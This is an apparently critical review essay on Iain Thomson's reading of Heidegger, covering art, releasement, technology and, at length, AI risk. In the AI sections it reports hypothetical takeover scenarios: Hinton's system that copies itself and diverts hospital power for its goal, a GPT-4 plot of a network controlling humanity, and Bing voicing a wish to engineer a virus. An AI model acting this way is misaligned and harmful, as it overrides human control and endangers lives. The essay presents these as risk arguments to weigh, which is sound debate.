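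Braver makes a similar complaint about Heidegger's theory of art, which is supposed to apply to all great works but best suits the painters of Heidegger's own period. Rodin left the stone rough so that viewers would notice it, whereas Michelangelo made marble look like cloth and flesh in his *Pietà*. Thomson uses Michelangelo's *David* to illustrate openness to what the stone suggests, but Braver thinks the finished statue looks inevitable and closes off every other possibility. These objections weaken the claim to have found the nature of art, but they do less harm to Thomson's argument about technology, which needs only some works that show things exceeding our concepts.

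### Using devices freely

If the trouble lies in how people understand things, they don't have to give up their machines. Heidegger recommended *Gelassenheit*, usually translated as "releasement" or "letting-be". He said that people should let technical devices into their daily lives but also leave them outside, staying free to let go of them at any time. Thomson calls this a free relation to technology, and his example is the Amish. Some of them leave their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls won't interrupt their time together. They may live with a new device for years before deciding whether it strengthens the community, and they have accepted electric barbecues but not cars.

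Thomson notices a difficulty with Heidegger's test of whether we can let go of our devices at any time, since someone with a pacemaker can't. Other people pass the test when they should fail it. An executive who gives up her phone every weekend to be more productive on Monday can let go of it easily, but she still treats her attention as a resource.

Thomson's other examples, the microscope, the synthesizer, the word processor and the language model, suggest that a better test is whether the device helps someone bring out meaning that is already there. By this test, a person may depend completely on a device and still use it freely. A biologist at a microscope may see something in a cell that she didn't know to look for, and a musician at a synthesizer may come across a sound that changes the piece. Writers can use a word processor to produce more pages a day, but they can also use it to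 rearrange a paragraph until they discover what they think. A language model fits less easily because it can write the paragraph for them.

These examples show that Thomson's version of Heidegger, at least, is not technophobic. The historical Heidegger did dislike much of modern technology, including typewriters. But he advised people to keep using devices, and they can follow that advice without sharing his tastes.

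### Waiting for another god

Feenberg still finds *Gelassenheit* too passive. He once translates it as "resignation and passivity", and he calls it Heidegger's "outright rejection of agency". Thomson replies that letting something be takes work, and that Feenberg says so himself when he writes that "every making must also include a letting-be". Dahlstrom agrees with Thomson that the change Heidegger wants is not a retreat from the world. That change would also have to alter particular practices, and Heidegger says that a free relation to modern technology requires a "decisive confrontation" with it.

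Heidegger's best-known remark on the subject, that only a god can save us, sounds fatalistic. He made it in a 1966 interview that *Der Spiegel* published after his death. Thomson translates it as "only another God can save us" and takes the god to be a cultural event so powerful that it changes a society's values all at once. The Greek temple has a similar role in Heidegger's essay on art, where it gives a community its sense of what matters. Nobody can produce such an event on demand, but Thomson thinks people can recognize and encourage small changes in the right direction.

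Thomson suggests that such a god seemed for a time to arrive in May 1968, when students and workers in France rose up against the existing order. The example shows that he means a political event rather than a supernatural one. It also shows how unreliable these events are, since he notes that the New Left student movement inadvertently helped bring Ronald Reagan to power.

Heidegger's own life provides a worse example, since in 1933 he thought he was witnessing a new beginning. According to Thomson, Feenberg believes that this discredits the hope itself. Thomson, as a pluralist, can reasonably answer that a movement claiming to have the one true understanding of a people and its destiny is not postmodern in his sense. But this test helps only those who apply it before they join, and an event that changes everyone's values at once may also change how they apply it.

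It is also uncertain whether a new understanding could change institutions. Thomson wants universities to unite around exposing and overcoming the present ontotheology. Sluga asks how thinking is supposed to change the material conditions people work under. Universities have split into specialisms partly because populations and knowledge have grown, and because travel lets Plato scholars and Aristotle scholars hold separate meetings. A community of Heideggerians looks to Sluga like one more specialism. He finds Thomson "more activist, more practical, more cheerful" than Heidegger, and asks where the god is in Thomson's account.

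Thomson doesn't have to choose between changing minds and changing institutions, and he argues that his approach and Feenberg's complement each other. People who want more from medicine than efficiency will ask for different hospitals, but to get them they will also need votes, money and seats on the committees that design hospitals. His Amish example also supports this, because leaving a phone in the outhouse is much easier when the neighbours do it too and no employer expects an answer before morning.

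## What does Thomson say about AI and existential risk?

Thomson wrote his 2025 book when ChatGPT was new. Some experts were predicting that AI would wipe out humanity, and others that it would solve our problems. Thomson doubts both predictions. He thinks superintelligent machines are "nowhere in the offing" and that excitement about them distracts from closer dangers, including the one Heidegger considered the greatest, that people will permanently see everything as a resource.

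### The pause letter and Szilard's petition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thomson compares it with a petition that the physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, addressed to President Truman in July 1945. In both cases, people who understood a new technology asked for restraint, but the work continued.

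Thomson's figures need some correction. He says the pause letter had more than 500 times as many signers as Szilard's petition, based on nearly 35,000 for the letter and 67 for the petition. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, written for the institute a year later, says only that more than 30,000 people signed. The 67 comes from *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, one of the signers. But Gest found 67 names from Chicago, at least 67 more on a version from Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and 18 on an earlier draft, or about 152 in all. A published list of the Chicago signers has 70 names. If everyone who signed any version counts, the ratio falls to about 200.

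The ratio means little in any case, because members of the public could sign the pause letter, whereas Szilard could approach only people who knew about a secret project. Those who signed his petition also faced worse consequences. Few of them could continue in the weapons industry after the war, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

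Thomson also says that Szilard wanted Truman to demonstrate the bomb harmlessly before using it on Japan. But in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) asked that the country not use the bomb unless it had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. The request for a demonstration appears in the Oak Ridge version of the petition, which Gest quotes, and in a report that Szilard and other Chicago scientists had issued a month earlier. Thomson is right that Truman probably never saw the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it back until August, and an official then filed it as secret.

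The comparison between Szilard's appeal and the AI pause letter is more useful as a story about experts whom nobody in power listened to than as a guide to AI. On 17 July 1945, the day after the bomb's makers tested it, Szilard was asking one man not to use it. The signers of the pause letter were asking many companies not to build something, and in later interviews they gave reasons ranging from copyright to the end of the world. Governments can also keep nuclear weapons without using them, whereas people build AI systems to use them.

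### Fear and anxiety

Thomson uses Heidegger's distinction between fear and anxiety to explain the mood of 2023. Fear has a specific object, such as an approaching bear, while anxiety has none, although it can attach itself to one thing after another. Anxiety comes from a sense of no longer being at home in the world. Thomson thinks much of the alarm about AI is anxiety, because people imagine that machines will enslave, replace or delete them but have only a vague idea of how this would happen. He compares this to horror films, in which a monster half hidden in shadow is more frightening than one in plain view.

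This describes the mood well, but it can't show that there is nothing to be afraid of. A hiker who hears something large moving in the dark may not know what it is, but it may still be a bear. Thomson says that anxiety about nuclear weapons neither can nor should fade away entirely. Vachnadze, who considers the discussion of nuclear technology one of the chapter's strongest parts, notes that fear and anxiety are mixed there, since a material threat sets off the anxiety. A material threat could set off anxiety about AI too.

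### Does a machine have to care to be dangerous?

Thomson's main philosophical argument is that a language model has no world of its own in which anything matters to it. He describes a model like GPT-4 as a *Dasein* (literally "being-here") without the "here", and agrees with the philosopher John Haugeland that "computers don't give a damn". He thinks there is currently nothing it is like to be a language model, just as there is nothing it is like to be a chair.

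Thomson uses this to argue that some famous AI scares are overblown. In February 2023, Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* published a conversation in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot said it loved him and wanted to engineer a deadly virus. Thomson points out that Roose had asked it to play its "shadow self", and that chatbots are supposed to follow instructions. He also imagines a follower of Derrida objecting that a book has no first-person world either. He answers that a book once expressed somebody's world, while a model only imitates the form of such expressions. He leaves open whether this could change, though he thinks the philosopher David Chalmers's estimate of a 25 percent chance that computers will become conscious within a decade was too high.

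Even if Thomson is right about all this, the systems could still be dangerous, because things that care about nothing, such as viruses, can do great harm. Thomson reports, for example, that a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged a screaming pedestrian for twenty feet because its accident procedure was to pull over to the kerb. He himself describes the worry about superintelligence in these terms. People who expect a catastrophe fear a very capable system with no concern for human interests, so learning that it has no concern for anything would hardly reassure them.

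Thomson's better argument is that a machine would need a purpose to turn against humanity, and it is unclear why a system that cares about nothing would adopt one. He says there is no evidence of AIs inventing their own ends, but he concedes it is "more plausible" that they might invent surprising means or subgoals for reaching the ends people have given them.

Thomson reports a scenario from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. A system given some goal might work out that it could achieve it better with millions of copies of itself, and might divert electricity from hospitals and water-purification plants to run them. The system wouldn't have to want anything for itself to do this. When Thomson asked GPT-4 to imagine a dystopia, it produced a similar plot, in which a network whose mission is to preserve human life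 calculates that the best way to do so is to control people completely. The reasoning in the plot is sound, though a Hollywood writer called the result a mishmash of clichés. The likelihood of such an outcome depends on how capable the systems become and what people connect them to, and an argument about care can't settle either question.

### The singularity

The "singularity" is the sudden appearance of an intelligence far beyond ours. In 2023 some people feared that making AI models larger would bring it about. GPT-2 had over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training), GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 reportedly had 1.7 trillion. Thomson replies that these people treat intelligence as a single quantity that depends on the number and speed of connections in a brain. On that view, a machine with enough connections must overtake us. He thinks human intelligence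 has many forms, some of which nobody can measure. He suggests that people who built their careers on mathematical ability feel replaced because AI is quicker at the kind of thinking they do best.

This is a good objection to anyone who thinks the singularity is inevitable. But a machine doesn't have to surpass people in every way to be dangerous. Thomson notes that no grandmaster can now beat the best chess programs, and their makers didn't need a theory of intelligence in general. A system that was far better than people at programming, planning and persuasion could be a serious problem even if it was worse at other things, such as humor. Thomson also moves too quickly from intelligence to consciousness when he says that the singularity is inevitable only if human *consciousness* is a product of neural connections. The prediction is about what machines will be able to do, and someone can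 make it without any view about consciousness.

Besides growing larger, models might improve by rewriting their own programming, a possibility Thomson compares to human gene editing and treats mainly as material for nightmares. A slower and more ordinary kind of self-improvement has since begun. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Doubling the pace falls far short of a singularity, and Thomson thinks people mistake the kind of intelligence that succeeds on well-specified tasks for the whole of intelligence. But the speed-up is enough to make his "nowhere in the offing" look overconfident.

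### The wish for history to end

Thomson thinks visions of doom and salvation both express a wish for history to be over. He traces the wish to Christianity, which replaced a view of time as an endless cycle, like the seasons, with a view of time as linear and having an end. He sees it in the panic over the Y2K computer bug and in OpenAI, whose founders, according to *Wired*, wanted to build computers smart and safe enough "to end history". He also suggests that people sometimes prefer a terrible future they can picture to one they can't.

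People may well have this wish, but a prediction can be true even if some people enjoy it for bad reasons. Stories about nuclear war and a ruined climate are just as apocalyptic, and Thomson takes both dangers seriously because there is evidence for them. Predictions about AI should also be judged on the evidence, but Vachnadze doesn't do this. He praises Heidegger's "middle ground" between corporate hype and nihilistic doom, but a position between two exaggerations could still be wrong.

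Heidegger's own story also looks rather like the ones Thomson distrusts. It has a greatest danger, which could close off the future for good, and a saving power that grows out of that danger. Thomson insists that the salvation he hopes for would keep history open. That makes the happy ending different, but the danger is still as final as in any other apocalyptic story.

### From GPT-4 to the Riemann hypothesis

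Much of Thomson's evidence about what AI can't do comes from trying out GPT-4. When he asked it for a philosophy joke, it told him that a philosopher had refused to tip the waiter because he was a proponent of "no-ethics". It also made up sources and answered difficult questions with bland lists of pros and cons. Thomson thinks GPT-4 fails in these ways because it has no world. A system without a world can't tell what is true in it, so it can only produce something that looks like a typical answer. He concludes that the best human thought goes well beyond what our technologies will probably ever reach on their own.

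In mathematics, this judgment held for less than two years. Understanding AI (November 2026) reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". Lean is a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". But the proof can't have been a repackaging of existing answers, because no earlier proof existed.

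Whether the proof undermines Thomson's claim about world-disclosure depends on what he means. If he means that only a being with a first-person world can bring out meaning, then no result could show that a machine had done so, and the proof doesn't refute him. Thomson could add that the Riemann hypothesis mattered to people long before Claude worked on it. But on this reading the claim implies nothing about how good a machine's work can be, so he can't use a machine's lack of a world to explain why GPT-4 wrote badly or to predict that its successors will.

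Thomson could instead judge disclosure by its results. Michelangelo found something in the marble that other people had not seen. It would then be hard to deny that a system does something similar when it helps find a proof mathematicians had missed for 167 years. So Thomson can still say that human beings are distinctive because things matter to them, but this no longer supports his forecast that machines will fall short.

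### Gene editing, lost jobs and "70 percent"

Thomson also discusses genetic engineering at length. Tools such as CRISPR cut DNA at a chosen point, and if the target is a reproductive cell or an embryo, later generations can inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui used CRISPR to make twin girls resistant to HIV, and he went to prison for three years. Thomson cites a study in which 16 percent of edited human embryos had unintended changes at the targeted DNA. He worries most that such edits could one day erase the capacity for world-disclosure, deliberately or as a side effect.

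The medical risks are real, but the larger worry is at least as vague as the predictions about AI, which Thomson calls "a fog-enshrouded bridge to nowhere". He doesn't name any genes that world-disclosure depends on or explain how a change in some families would reach everyone. He describes gene drives, which could force a gene through a whole mosquito population, but human generations take decades, so people would have a long time to notice. Thomson also shares Heidegger's opposition to reducing people to their biology. If world-disclosure depends on language and upbringing as well as genes, it should be harder to delete by accident.

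Thomson has better evidence for harms that have already begun. More than three million people in the United States drive taxis or trucks, and losing that work to automated vehicles could destroy a driver's way of life. He also describes a program for screening job applicants that gave extra points for "baseball" and deducted points for "softball", because it had learned from the records of a company that discriminated against women. Thomson agrees with the researcher Meredith Whittaker that such harms are the true and immediate threat. They are more immediate, but a biased hiring program is no evidence against the possibility of a system that nobody can control, and people can worry about both. For displaced workers he recommends retraining, perhaps with the help of AI, but that will work only if there are jobs that machines don't learn to do before the workers can.

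Thomson ends with a warning from Dreyfus, who taught his students to worry less about computers becoming like people than about people becoming like computers. Thomson imagines a reader who asks an AI for a story in the style of her favourite authors, with herself as the heroine, and gets it almost at once. It might be only "70 percent" as good as the best writers' work, but it would be convenient and flattering, and she might learn to be satisfied with it. Students are especially vulnerable because they can't yet tell expert writing from a mediocre imitation.

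The number is only an illustration, and an odd choice for Thomson, who objects to measuring intelligence on a single scale. He extends the worry to driverless cars, which he expects to remain far worse than the best drivers. But most people don't ride with the best drivers, so a car that was safer than the average driver would save lives. And readers will no longer be settling for less if machines come to write as well as the best authors.

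Part of the worry would remain even then. A reader who gets only what she asks for is unlikely to come across a book that changes what she wants, which is why Thomson prefers to explore great writers who don't suit his existing tastes. She could ask a model to surprise her, but only if she already wanted to be surprised. Better machines would make this problem worse by giving her less reason to look elsewhere.

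### Treating the symptoms

Thomson does not think the answer to these dangers is simply more control. He expects more control to treat the symptoms of enframing while strengthening its cause. He makes this criticism of Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, who in *The Age of AI* want people to shape the future with their values. He also believes constant demands for immediate action make it hard to think.

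In a footnote, Thomson admits that the worst symptoms "might kill the patient" while people are still looking for the deeper cause. He therefore wants them to work on both, and he says that Heidegger paid too little attention to the symptoms. This deserves more than a footnote, because by his own reckoning the change to a postmodern understanding of being began more than two centuries ago and is far from complete. If AI could cause a catastrophe within decades, treating the symptoms has to come first, and Thomson says little about how to do that.

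Thomson's own examples suggest that control sometimes works. Activists turned anxiety about the bomb into a broad consensus against using it, which he calls real progress. A pause is also an unusual form of control, since Thomson says it was partly meant to give people more time to think. Heidegger complained that humanity had "acted too much and thought too little", so his followers have a good reason to support a pause.

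Thomson says only that the pause letter had so far gone unheeded, but the idea behind it has persisted. In the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They are closer to the signers of Szilard's petition than the public who signed in 2023, because they work for the companies that build the technology and appealed to a government. But they asked for less than a pause, and the tools to slow development might never be used.
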